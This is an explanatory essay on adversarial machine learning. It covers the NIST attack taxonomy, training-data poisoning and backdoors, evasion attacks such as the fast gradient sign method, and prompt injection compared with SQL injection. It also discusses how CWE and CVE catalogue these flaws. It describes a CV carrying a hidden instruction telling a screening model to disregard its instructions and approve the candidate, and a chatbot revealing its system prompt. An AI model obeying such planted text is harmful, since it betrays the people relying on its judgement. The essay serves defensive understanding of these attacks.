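# Why attacks on AI systems exploit statistical learning and the human work of labelling, prompting and policy tuning

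## What sets the behaviour of a learning system, and who can write to it?

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, face recognition and chatbots work this way. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such software and defences against them. The field's main reference work is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines these attacks as ones that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of learning systems.

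The NIST definition excludes attacks on AI systems that would work just as well against any website, such as stealing an administrator's password to edit a chatbot's database. An attack that fits the definition can succeed even when the code is correct and nobody has broken in, because the attacker supplies some of the material that determines the system's behaviour.

### How a classifier gets its rules

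A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. People can write its rules by hand. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (2025) gives the example of a rule that classifies a review as positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front. Such rules break when the data change, and they interact in ways that are hard to foresee, so most classifiers are built by supervised learning instead. Someone collects a training set, which is a list of inputs, each with a label (the wanted answer). An algorithm then searches for a function that reproduces the labels and, ideally, also gives the right answer on new inputs.

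The textbook's worked case is a film review that the program has boiled down to six numbers, or features: three words from a list of positive words, two from a list of negative ones, one for the presence of "no", three first- or second-person pronouns, zero for the lack of an exclamation mark, and 4.19 for the logarithm of the review's length. Each feature has a weight. The classifier multiplies features by weights, adds the results, and adds a constant called the bias, here 0.1:

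z = (2.5 × 3) − (5.0 × 2) − (1.2 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) + (2.0 × 0) + (0.7 × 4.19) + 0.1 = 0.833

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns this sum into a probability, in this case 0.70. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the output is "positive".

In a real classifier, training sets the weights and the bias, which are the model's parameters, so no programmer picks the −5.0. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. The usual loss for this kind of classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the labelled class. For the film review, the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36, if the label is "positive", and −ln 0.30, or about 1.20, if it is "negative". The training algorithm, gradient descent, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight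 on positive words goes from 2.5 to about 2.59 if the annotator labelled the review positive, and to about 2.29 if they labelled it negative. The code and the review are the same in both cases, so the annotator's label alone determines which way the weight moves.

Neural networks work the same way at a much larger scale. Jurafsky and Martin describe a network as many such classifiers stacked on top of one another. Modern networks also learn their own features, so nobody draws up a list of positive words. As a result, their parameters don't correspond to named features. An engineer can say what the −5.0 above is for, but can rarely do so for one weight among billions.

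### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model is a classifier too. Its input is the text so far, its classes are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and its output is a probability for each. In the first stage, pre-training, nobody has to add labels, because the next token in the text is the right answer. Whoever writes a web page therefore supplies both the example and the label, usually without knowing it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need some 60,000 years to read that much.

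Pre-training alone makes a poor assistant. When somebody asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request of the same sort, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old". *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses this example to show why developers keep training a model after pre-training. *The Post-Training Frontier* (Sharma, 2026), a Stanford lecture, describes a middle stage after pre-training, which uses less text from more targeted domains, followed by the stages that turn a predictor into an assistant.

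The first of these is instruction tuning, in which developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to predict the answers token by token, as before. People write some of these pairs. For the Aya dataset, 3,000 volunteers wrote 204,000 of them in 65 languages. Developers also convert older datasets with templates or have another language model produce the pairs. A small number of examples can have a large effect. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment in which adding 500 examples of safe answers to a large tuning set made models substantially less harmful. A small number of malicious examples could plausibly have a similarly large effect.

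The next stage uses preference comparisons, in which a rater judges which of two answers is better. In one example from a public dataset, the question was whether garlic helps with colds, and the rater preferred an answer saying that it can help but may make you stink to one saying that it might be one of the best natural antibiotics. Recording that choice takes no medical training, which is why such data are cheap to collect. The raters may be trained annotators or other language models, and developers also extract implicit preferences from online sources. Customers also contributed to the work that led up to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, because the developers drew the prompts from requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's applications.

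Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is again the sigmoid, so a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model's rule for choosing outputs is called its policy. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* describes a further kind of training, in which rewards come without a rater because a program can verify the answers, as with sums.

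Even with all parameters fixed, a model's behaviour depends on the prompt, the text it receives when it is used. The prompt usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The user's message follows, along with any documents the application fetched. The model receives all of this as one stream of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions. Vassilev and colleagues liken this weakness to the one behind SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

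### Four ways to tune a policy

A shop or a software firm that runs a model will want to adjust it after launch. Policy tuning is the general name for this, and it covers four kinds of change that are easy to run together:

- Further training on examples. The operator adds new requests with approved answers, and the parameters change.
- Rewards. The operator changes what earns a high score, for instance by training the reward model on fresh ratings, and the parameters follow the scores.
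- Written policy. The operator changes rules in plain language, such as the largest refund that needs no approval. The rules may go straight into the system prompt, or into the guidelines that annotators follow.
- Thresholds. The operator moves the score at which a filter blocks something. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 lets more doubtful cases through at once, with no training at all.

In practice they influence one another. Jurafsky and Martin describe developers who prompted a language model with the guidelines written for human annotators and had it generate training examples. Editing such guidelines changes the training data without anyone writing a label.

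### A shop's support assistant

An imaginary online shop uses a language model from an outside supplier as its support assistant. The assistant reads customer email, writes replies and can issue refunds. Customers rate each reply with a thumb up or down, and every month the shop uses the ratings to train the assistant further. A separate classifier, the abuse filter, scores each email before it reaches the assistant and blocks those above a threshold. Contractors labelled the emails used to train the filter, and they continue to label new ones.

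| Part | What it settles | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | General knowledge and habits of language | Anyone whose web pages the supplier collects |
| Example answers | Tone, format, what a good reply looks like | Shop staff, outside annotators, other models |
| Ratings | Which replies become more common | Any customer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, including refund rules | Developers, and any support manager with edit rights |
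| Incoming email | The rest of the prompt | Anyone with an email address |
| Filter labels | What counts as abuse | Contractors |
| Filter threshold | How high a score leads to blocking | The operations team |
| Refund code | How money moves once the assistant asks | Programmers |

Only the last row is source code in the usual sense, but every row helps decide whether a customer gets a refund. In most software teams, a colleague reads a change to the refund code before it goes live, and a log records who made it. A careful shop can apply some of these checks to the other rows by keeping old versions of the system prompt and having two contractors label each email. It is unclear how many firms do this. For some rows, such checks are impractical. If an employee had to approve each email before the assistant read it, the shop would save little by having an assistant, and nobody can read all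 the pre-training text.

Review is also less effective when it does happen. A programmer can usually trace what a line of code will do by reading it. A supervisor checking a contractor's label can tell whether it is right for that email, but not how it will affect the way the filter classifies the next thousand.

### The NIST classification

NIST published its taxonomy in January 2024 and revised it in March 2025. The revision expanded the part on generative AI and renamed one class of attack from "abuse" to "misuse", as its lead author explained in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*. This edition is still current, and NIST's page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues lists two correction notices, from April and June 2025, but no successor. NIST has since issued a draft AI profile for its general cybersecurity framework, but the profile doesn't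 replace any existing framework, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

The taxonomy separates predictive AI, which assigns classes or numbers, from generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The shop's filter is predictive and its assistant is generative. For both types, the taxonomy sorts attacks by stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker, like most of the shop's customers, knows little or nothing about it.

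An attack takes place during either training or deployment. In evasion, the attacker changes an input during deployment so that a trained model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In the film review above, swapping one neutral word for a word on the negative list takes 5 off the sum, and the probability of "positive" drops from 0.70 to below 0.02. In poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training data or labels so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. It usually requires access at both stages, because someone has to plant the trigger and later present it.

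NIST begins with three attacker goals that security engineers have long used, though it names them slightly differently. An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system, as when a corrupted abuse filter blocks ordinary complaints. An integrity violation makes the system produce what the attacker wants, such as a refund the shop does not owe. A privacy compromise leaks information, such as another customer's address or the text of the system prompt. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs.

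Capabilities are what the attacker can control. NIST lists six for predictive AI and four for generative AI, with three in common.

| Capability | NIST lists it for | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Both | Sending emails or ratings that later enter training |
| Model control | Both | Supplying a model with altered parameters |
| Query access | Both | Sending messages and watching what comes back |
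| Testing data control | Predictive | Wording an email that the filter will score |
| Label limit | Predictive | Writing an email that a contractor will label |
| Source code control | Predictive | Altering a library that the training program uses |
| Resource control | Generative | Planting text in an email or page that the assistant reads |

An attacker under a "label limit" can add examples to the training set but cannot choose their labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anybody can submit a file to a shared platform and antivirus signatures or other outside methods then supply the label. Poisoning under this limit is called clean-label poisoning. Creating a backdoor this way typically takes more poisoned examples than when the attacker controls the labels, but NIST considers clean-label poisoning the more realistic threat.

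At the shop, the label limit applies to a customer who wants to corrupt the abuse filter, because he can write any email he likes but a contractor decides its label. It does not apply to a dishonest contractor, who chooses the labels for the emails in her queue. Nor does it apply to the customer when he attacks the assistant instead, because there he both writes the email and gives the rating. NIST does not list the label limit for generative AI, although ratings and preference comparisons are effectively labels, and who controls them matters just as much.

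The capability lists fit two other rows of the shop's table badly, because neither list has an entry for editing the system prompt or moving a filter's threshold. NIST leaves attacks on the platform around a model to ordinary security taxonomies, which would cover an outsider who broke into the prompt editor. It is harder to classify a support manager who is authorised to edit the prompt and pastes in a paragraph that a stranger recommended.

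## How do these attacks differ from ordinary software flaws?

A conventional application flaw is a mistake in a program's code, configuration or design that lets someone break its security rules. The best-known example is SQL injection, an attack on databases. NIST compares it to the mixing of instructions and documents in a prompt. Engineers understand SQL injection and know how to prevent it, so it is a good basis for comparison.

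### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is the language that most programs use to query databases. Suppose the imaginary shop has a page on which staff look up orders by surname. The program joins a fixed piece of SQL to whatever somebody types and sends the result to the database:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show where the surname begins and ends. This works until someone looks up O'Brien:

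`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname, tries to interpret the remaining letters as SQL, and returns an error. An attacker exploits the same mistake deliberately by typing an apostrophe followed by valid SQL. If that SQL adds a condition that is true of every row, the database returns every customer's orders. In bad cases, the attacker can also change the data or run his own code on the database server.

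The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder, `WHERE surname = ?`, and the surname separately. The database works out the query's structure before it handles the surname, so an apostrophe can no longer change that structure. O'Brien's orders appear, and the attacker gets an empty list because no customer has the surname he typed. The programmer only has to rewrite the query, and the change protects against every string that anyone could type, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The shop loses no functionality, because a surname never needed to work as an instruction.

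### A CV with a hidden instruction

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C describes a program that screens job applications. The program combines the recruiter's instruction, to score whether a CV meets the requirements, with the text of the CV and sends both to a language model. One candidate has hidden an instruction in his CV for the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve him for interview. If the model complies, he has carried out a prompt injection, which means a language model has followed text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The injection is indirect because the text arrived in a document and the candidate never had access to the system.

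In both attacks, a programmer joined trusted text to a stranger's text, which crossed the trust boundary, the line between inputs a system may act on and inputs it must treat as possibly hostile. The difference appears when the programmer looks for an equivalent of the placeholder. A database has a grammar that determines which parts of a query are commands. A language model, David C writes, has only the "next token", and the candidate's words enter the calculation of that token in the same way as the recruiter's. If the programmer puts tags around the CV and adds a sentence stating that everything between them is data, the tags and the sentence are just more tokens, and how much they affect the output depends on the model's training.

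Such measures do help. David C cites work at Microsoft which found that marking data as data makes injection harder, and he also mentions scanning inputs for attacks and training models to prioritise instructions. He objects that all of these impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none, so they make an attack less likely without ruling it out. Suppose that together they stopped 99% of attempts. A candidate who could try 100 unrelated wordings would still have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one through. Against a parameterised query, his chance would be zero however many times he tried.

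### The confusable deputy

David C would rather classify prompt injection as a different old kind of flaw, the confused deputy. A deputy is a program that acts for people who lack its permissions. For example, the shop's invoice program might have permission to write to the accounts folder and let customers save a copy of their invoice there under any file name. If a customer enters the name of the shop's ledger, the program uses its own permission to overwrite a file that the customer isn't allowed to touch. Programmers can prevent this in an ordinary program by checking every request against the permissions of the person who made it, because they know where each request comes from.

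David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The shop's assistant has permission to call the refund code, and a sentence in a stranger's email may lead it to do so. The usual fix would require the refund code to check whether the request came from the shop's rules or from the email. But the model computes its output from all of the text at once, and the resulting call carries no reliable record of which sentence caused it. David C therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool they connect to the model, to limit those tools with ordinary code, and to abandon the application if the remaining risk is too high.

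This account is convincing for present models, but it isn't a proof. David C writes in one place that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and in another that the risk cannot be mitigated. His evidence concerns how current models process text, and somebody may build one that keeps instructions apart from data. Computer memory is a rough precedent. Attackers have long exploited programs that let incoming data overflow into places where the processor treats it as instructions, and David C notes that some ARM processors now tag memory by purpose and enforce the separation.

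Even if a model had such a separation, the recruiter would face a problem that the shop's programmer never had. A surname only has to match a row in a table, whereas a CV is meant to influence the score. An honest line about ten years of nursing rightly raises the score. A line claiming that the candidate is the finest nurse of her generation may raise it too, even though it isn't an instruction. This makes it hard to say where persuasion ends and attack begins, a question that doesn't arise with SQL.

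David C worries that developers are now building generative AI into most applications without dealing with its risks, as they once did with SQL. SQL injection attacks began in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, by which time SQL was a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk. He says SQL injection is now rare in websites. It is still common enough in software at large to rank second in the 2025 list of dangerous weaknesses from MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the main public catalogues of software flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*. SQL injection has lasted this long despite having a complete and easy fix, so a flaw with only partial remedies will probably last longer.

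### The claim that no bug is needed

Marcus Comiter argued in 2019, before prompt injection had a name, that attacks on AI are "fundamentally different" from traditional cyberattacks. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for policymakers from Harvard's Belfer Center, he writes that traditional attacks depend on bugs or other human mistakes, whereas attacks on AI depend on limits in the algorithms that nobody can currently fix.

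Comiter starts from the fact that a model learns only from its dataset. The patterns it learns work well on inputs that resemble the examples in that dataset. The dataset is finite, so an attacker can keep inventing variations in search of one that the examples don't cover. Comiter's main illustration is a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, which lead a self-driving car to treat it as a green light. The attacker needs no "hacking" and may not even need a computer. An attacker who can reach the dataset can also poison it.

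The point about hacking has practical consequences in American law. Many provisions of the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depend on whether someone gained access to a computer without authorisation. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) observe that many attacks on AI, such as putting tape on a road sign, involve no such access. They advised against amending the statute for now, because its clause on damage may apply and other laws probably cover malicious attacks.

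Comiter is right that correct code does not protect against these attacks, but he contrasts them too sharply with traditional ones, because plenty of conventional vulnerabilities do not involve faulty code either. For example, the MD5 algorithm computes short fingerprints of files, and it turned out that an attacker could construct two different files with the same fingerprint. A programmer could implement MD5 correctly and still ship a vulnerable product. Comiter also writes that existing cybersecurity and policy tools cannot solve the problem, yet he proposes a compliance programme modelled on the one for payment cards.

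### The case for treating them as ordinary vulnerabilities

Many security specialists see no need for a separate category for attacks on AI systems. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It lists design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment as possible causes, along with software defects. A hidden line in a CV and tape on a stop sign both fit this definition.

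In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute argue that a system's vulnerabilities depend on its surroundings, which have changed for machine learning. Buildings were not vulnerable to aircraft before anyone invented the aeroplane. Likewise, image classifiers were not vulnerable to stickers on stop signs until engineers put the classifiers in cars.

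Musser and colleagues point out that attacks on AI systems are not new, since people have been trying to evade spam filters and manipulate recommendation algorithms for decades. Their paper came out of a July 2022 workshop that Georgetown University and Stanford organised for people from industry, government, law and academic research. The participants found real differences between AI vulnerabilities and ordinary software ones, but did not think these were large enough to justify separate processes for handling them. They recommended extending existing risk management methods and giving security teams extra training. In a footnote, Musser and colleagues go further and deny that vulnerabilities in deep learning are "different in kind" from others.

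However, the broad definition applies only when there is a security policy to violate. The shop's order page has an obvious policy, which is that a search for one surname must not return other people's orders. It is harder to identify a policy for a classifier, because everyone expects it to make some mistakes. Spring and colleagues suggest that the acceptable error rate might serve as the policy, though they concede that security analysts find such statistical policies hard to reason about.

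Suppose, for example, that the shop accepts that its abuse filter misses 2% of abusive emails, or 200 out of 10,000 a month. One customer then finds a wording that the filter always misses and sends 50 emails. The overall rate rises to about 2.5%, which could easily pass for an ordinary bad month, even though the filter now catches none of his emails. Each of the 50 is the sort of error that the shop had agreed to tolerate, but together they are a security problem because he can produce the error whenever he wants.

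### Differences of kind and of degree

Musser and colleagues list four ways AI vulnerabilities differ from those in traditional software: where they come from, how people repair them, how persistent and widespread they are, and what counts as a vulnerability.

An engineer who investigates an SQL injection can find the line of code that put user input into the query. A weakness in a trained model generally comes from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. If a shop trained its email filter twice with the same program, on emails from two different years, each version would have its own blind spots. Nobody could find these blind spots by reading the program, and they are hard to predict before training has finished.

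Some of these weaknesses don't last. The shop retrains its assistant every month, so a wording that produces an undeserved refund in May may fail in June, even if nobody noticed or fixed anything. If a firm tunes a separate copy of a model for each device, an attack or defence developed on one copy may fail on the next. Conventional software changes too, but security teams can track its numbered versions. Spring and colleagues describe a scanner that identifies a web server as Apache 2.2.31 and looks up the flaws known for that version. No comparable scan exists for weaknesses in learning algorithms, partly because vendors seldom disclose which algorithm a product uses. The difference is one of degree, because better record-keeping would narrow it.

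Repair also differs mostly in degree. Correcting a model may require retraining, which can be expensive and can make the model worse at its normal work, and sometimes it isn't feasible. Musser and colleagues therefore expect operators to rely more on reducing the damage and to leave more systems online with known weaknesses. Operators of conventional software do this too. For example, they keep SMB, a common file-sharing protocol, off the public internet because they don't trust it to withstand attack.

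Disclosure customs differ. In conventional security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor first and publishes once there is a fix. Spring and colleagues describe a "zero notification" habit among machine-learning researchers, who tend to publish attacks without warning anyone who uses the algorithm. Researchers could change that habit, but it would be harder to decide whom to notify, since a general method like gradient descent has no owner.

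The difference looks more like one of kind when it comes to what counts as a vulnerability. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person wearing sunglasses, which can defeat face recognition. She may be evading the system, or it may be a sunny day, and the image is the same either way. The order page has a specification, because anyone can state which rows it should return for any surname and check whether it did. Nobody can write such a specification for picking out a given face in every photograph, which is why developers train face recognisers on examples.

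This is much of why AI systems are hard to test. Testers can't try every input to an ordinary program either, but a programmer can sometimes show from the code that a whole class of inputs is harmless, as with the placeholder. To show the same for the CV screener, she would first have to define which texts are harmless, and the recruiter bought the screener because he couldn't define what a good CV looks like.

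Hand-written software can also lack a complete specification. A spam filter made of hand-written rules has no complete specification of spam, and spammers can get past it without finding a bug. Musser and colleagues are right about this continuity between learned and hand-written software. Machine learning has put software without a specification into many more places, some of which, like the refund desk, used to have firm rules.

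At present, a programmer can eliminate SQL injection from a query but not prompt injection from an assistant that reads strangers' email. Whether this is a fundamental difference between the two kinds of flaw depends on future research.

### A vulnerability note about an algorithm

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC tried to fit machine learning into its normal procedures by publishing vulnerability note VU#425163. Such notes usually describe a flaw in a product, but this one described a flaw in a method, the training of neural networks by gradient descent.

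Let f be a network trained in this way, and let x be an input that f labels y. The note's formal claim is that an attacker can find another input x′, less than some distance ε from x, to which f gives a different label of the attacker's choosing. This makes sense if ε stands for a change so small that a person would overlook it or think nothing of it. The claim would be too strong if it covered every ε, however small. An ordinary network's output changes gradually with its input, so a small enough change doesn't affect the label unless x is already on the border between two classes.

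CERT/CC estimated that these attacks take between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time. Its examples include audio clips that a speech recogniser transcribes as whatever the attacker wants, spectacle frames that make a face recogniser report the wrong person, and a March 2019 demonstration in which stickers on a closed road made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes.

The note also fitted badly into the rest of the standard form. Under "Solution", CERT/CC wrote that it knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training set, and layers of conventional protection around the model. Adversarial training makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee protection. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note did not concern a particular product. The severity score is 0 because every component is blank.

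Spring and colleagues later filled in those blanks as an experiment. Scorers using the usual system must assume a reasonable worst case, which includes a car crash because anyone can use the algorithm for any purpose. The attack can also be carried out over a network, without a password or a user's mistake. These inputs produced a score of 10.0, the maximum. The researchers doubted that the score was sensible and suspected that the scoring system was at fault.

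Spring and colleagues also asked whether the note should have a CVE number. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the international list of publicly known flaws, and much everyday security work relies on its numbers. US federal agencies told to patch all known vulnerabilities generally take this to mean those on the list. Spring and colleagues went through the rules of the time clause by clause and concluded that the flaw qualified. One rule called for a single number for a method that nobody can use securely, and MD5, which already had a number, was a precedent for listing an algorithm. Several of them still thought that the flaw belonged in a catalogue of weakness types, because it had no owner who could repair it. The CVE Program has since adopted new rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which took effect that August.

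### Two entries in the weakness catalogue

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of weakness. Each CWE entry describes a general kind of flaw, while a CVE number identifies one case of it in particular versions of a product. In 2020, Spring and colleagues found only one CWE entry on attacks against machine learning, CWE-1039. It covers products that automatically recognise images, sounds or other complex inputs but do not guard properly against evasion. MITRE announced major updates to CWE-1039 in *CWE Version 4.17 Now Available* (2025).

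Not all the cases filed under CWE-1039 clearly involve machine learning. GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists an April 2025 flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in with a face or fingerprint, that allowed an attacker to pass as someone else. It also lists a 2023 flaw in the way some Cisco products inspect file transfers, though nothing in Cisco's description of that flaw suggests machine learning.

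Prompt injection has had its own entry, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, since November 2024. MITRE classifies it under command injection, alongside older attacks in which data turns into instructions. This is close to the comparison that David C considers dangerous. MITRE also rates cleaning user input as a highly effective remedy, whereas David C warns that attackers have endless ways to rephrase an attack to avoid a filter.

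The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because MITRE's first worked example is unusually easy. In it, a program asks a user for two CWE IDs and has a language model explain the difference between the entries. A valid ID consists of "CWE-" and some digits, so a one-line check can reject everything else. This works as well as a parameterised query, but only because the program doesn't need free text. The same kind of check wouldn't work for a program that has to read CVs or customer emails, which follow no such pattern.

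MITRE's other example is less convincing. In it, a joke-telling chatbot has a secret code in its system prompt and reveals it to anyone who asks. MITRE adds a paragraph to the prompt forbidding this and says the risk is "significantly mitigated", but gives no test results. It then recommends keeping secrets out of prompts, which is sounder advice.

The CV attack may not belong in this entry. MITRE advises in a usage note that a different weakness may be the root cause when a program builds its prompt from untrustworthy third-party sources, as can happen in indirect injection. The same applies to jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

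According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 4.20 of the catalogue, released on 30 April 2026, brought together the common weaknesses of AI products in one view. The catalogue began with mistakes in code, but version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, allows an entry to name stages in the life of an AI system, such as training, as the point where a weakness arises. CWE-1427 now uses this feature.

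### When a prompt injection gets a CVE number

The CVE Program has had a working group on AI since August 2024, according to *No CVE No Problem*, a post by the security company Zafran. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should receive CVE numbers, and prompt injection is one of its main subjects. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications of AI models, and few in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the same position in its title.

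In practice, numbering largely follows this approach. GCVE's *CWE 1427* lists a flaw that exposed the contents of private issues in GitLab, a platform for software projects. The attacker used prompt injection, and GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. In November 2026, a flaw in how the coding tool DeepSeek-Reasonix collects documents for its prompt received a number. The record names the function at fault, and version 2.53.0 contains the fix. Both cases closely resemble conventional vulnerabilities, with an owner, affected versions and an upgrade.

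Such cases are still few. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 CVE records under CWE-1427. The whole CVE list already had about 140,000 entries in August 2020. The 29 are not a complete count of prompt injections, because whoever files a record may choose a different weakness or none. The newest, dated 11 November 2026, concerns REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant reveals its system prompt to users who ask in the right way. The flaw is rated medium severity, and the record lists every version up to 1.0.0 as affected and none as fixed.

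Assigning vulnerability identifiers to applications makes sense because an application has an owner who can restrict what text reaches the model and what the model's output can trigger. But a weakness in the model itself may go unrecorded. Zafran argues that the lack of identifiers for AI-specific problems delays their repair after discovery. Zafran sells security products and has an interest in the matter, but the concern is reasonable. If one model follows hostile text more readily than its competitors, every product built on it inherits the weakness. The present approach may give each of those products its own identifier without giving one to the model.

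## Which properties of statistical learning do attackers use?

Attacks on trained models use several properties of statistical learning that developers also depend on.

### The average input and the worst one

Training a classifier means looking for parameters that make the average loss on the training set as small as possible. With θ for the parameters, n for the number of examples, xᵢ for an input, yᵢ for its label and L for the loss, the aim is:

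minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ L(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

An attacker has no interest in the average. In evasion, he starts from one input and looks for the change δ that makes the loss on it as large as possible. A developer who wanted to prepare for this would have to minimise a different quantity:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ [maximum of L(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) over all δ in Δ(xᵢ)]

Δ(xᵢ) is the set of changes that the developer expects an attacker to be able to make. For a photograph, it might contain all changes that alter no pixel by more than 3% of the brightness range. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) compares versions of these two objectives that average over all possible inputs instead of a sample. Under the ordinary objective, a feature is worth using if it predicts the label, no matter how easily somebody could tamper with it.

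Suppose the shop's abuse filter is trained on a million emails with an average loss of 0.05, for a total loss of 50,000. Two of the emails are abusive but worded so politely that they resemble thousands of ordinary complaints. The filter gives each a 0.25% chance of being abuse, so each adds about 6 to the total loss. Shifting the weights to catch both would remove at most about 12 from the total but add more than that on the ordinary complaints, so training leaves them misclassified. This compromise is sensible while such emails are rare, but more will arrive once a customer notices that polite abuse gets through.

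Even the worst-case objective understates what an attacker can do. It averages over the training inputs, but an attacker can choose the input that is easiest to alter. It also covers only the changes in Δ, which keep an input close to the original, and a customer who writes an email from scratch has no original.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that a large enough network can represent practically any function, including one that resists small changes to its input. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function. They compare the trained network to a Potemkin village because it works well on naturally occurring data but fails on inputs that hardly ever occur.

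### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial images that look identical to the originals because the networks are too close to linear, so their output behaves too much like a plain weighted sum. When researchers first found such images, some had suspected that the networks were too irregular, with outputs that jumped between neighbouring inputs.

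A linear scorer of the same kind as the film-review classifier could have 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100 × 100 greyscale picture, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.05. The attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others, so each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Over 10,000 pixels, the total increase is 5. A score of −2.5 becomes 2.5, and the probability given by the sigmoid rises from 8% to 92%.

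If the changes are just as large but have random signs, as they might with a noisy camera, most of them cancel out. The typical total is √10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved, and the probability stays at about 8%. Somebody who tested the scorer with random noise would conclude that it was very stable.

Changing each of n inputs by ε can move the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. With the same weights, a change of only 0.0005 to each pixel in a million-pixel picture is enough to move the score by 5. Small contributions also add up in text, although a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. If the abuse filter subtracts 0.02 for each of many harmless words, 200 of them lower an email's score by 4.

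A neural network is more than a single weighted sum, but the software that trains it can also compute how the loss responds to a tiny change in each input. In what they called the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raised the loss:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be a large change to a photograph, but people can still read the digits because nearly all the pixels are black or white. One type of network, which got about 1% of ordinary digits wrong, misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

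Goodfellow and colleagues then tried adversarial training, a rough way of pursuing the worst-case objective. They gave altered and clean digits equal weight and generated new alterations as the network changed. The error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on digits with random noise of up to the same size. Those networks still got 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits wrong, depending on the type of noise, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out. The 17.9% is probably too favourable, because they measured it with the same simple attack they had used in training.

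The linear explanation is too simple for real networks. Many of them divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear only within each region. If the explanation were strictly true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. It concludes that the basic assumption behind the linear explanation is false. The attack can work under a weaker assumption, that the slope at the starting point is a fair guide over a short distance.

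If the weights shrink in proportion as the number of inputs grows, εmn stays the same, so the formula doesn't prove that larger inputs are always more fragile. It also doesn't explain why training would give weight to patterns that nobody can see, because it takes the weights as given.

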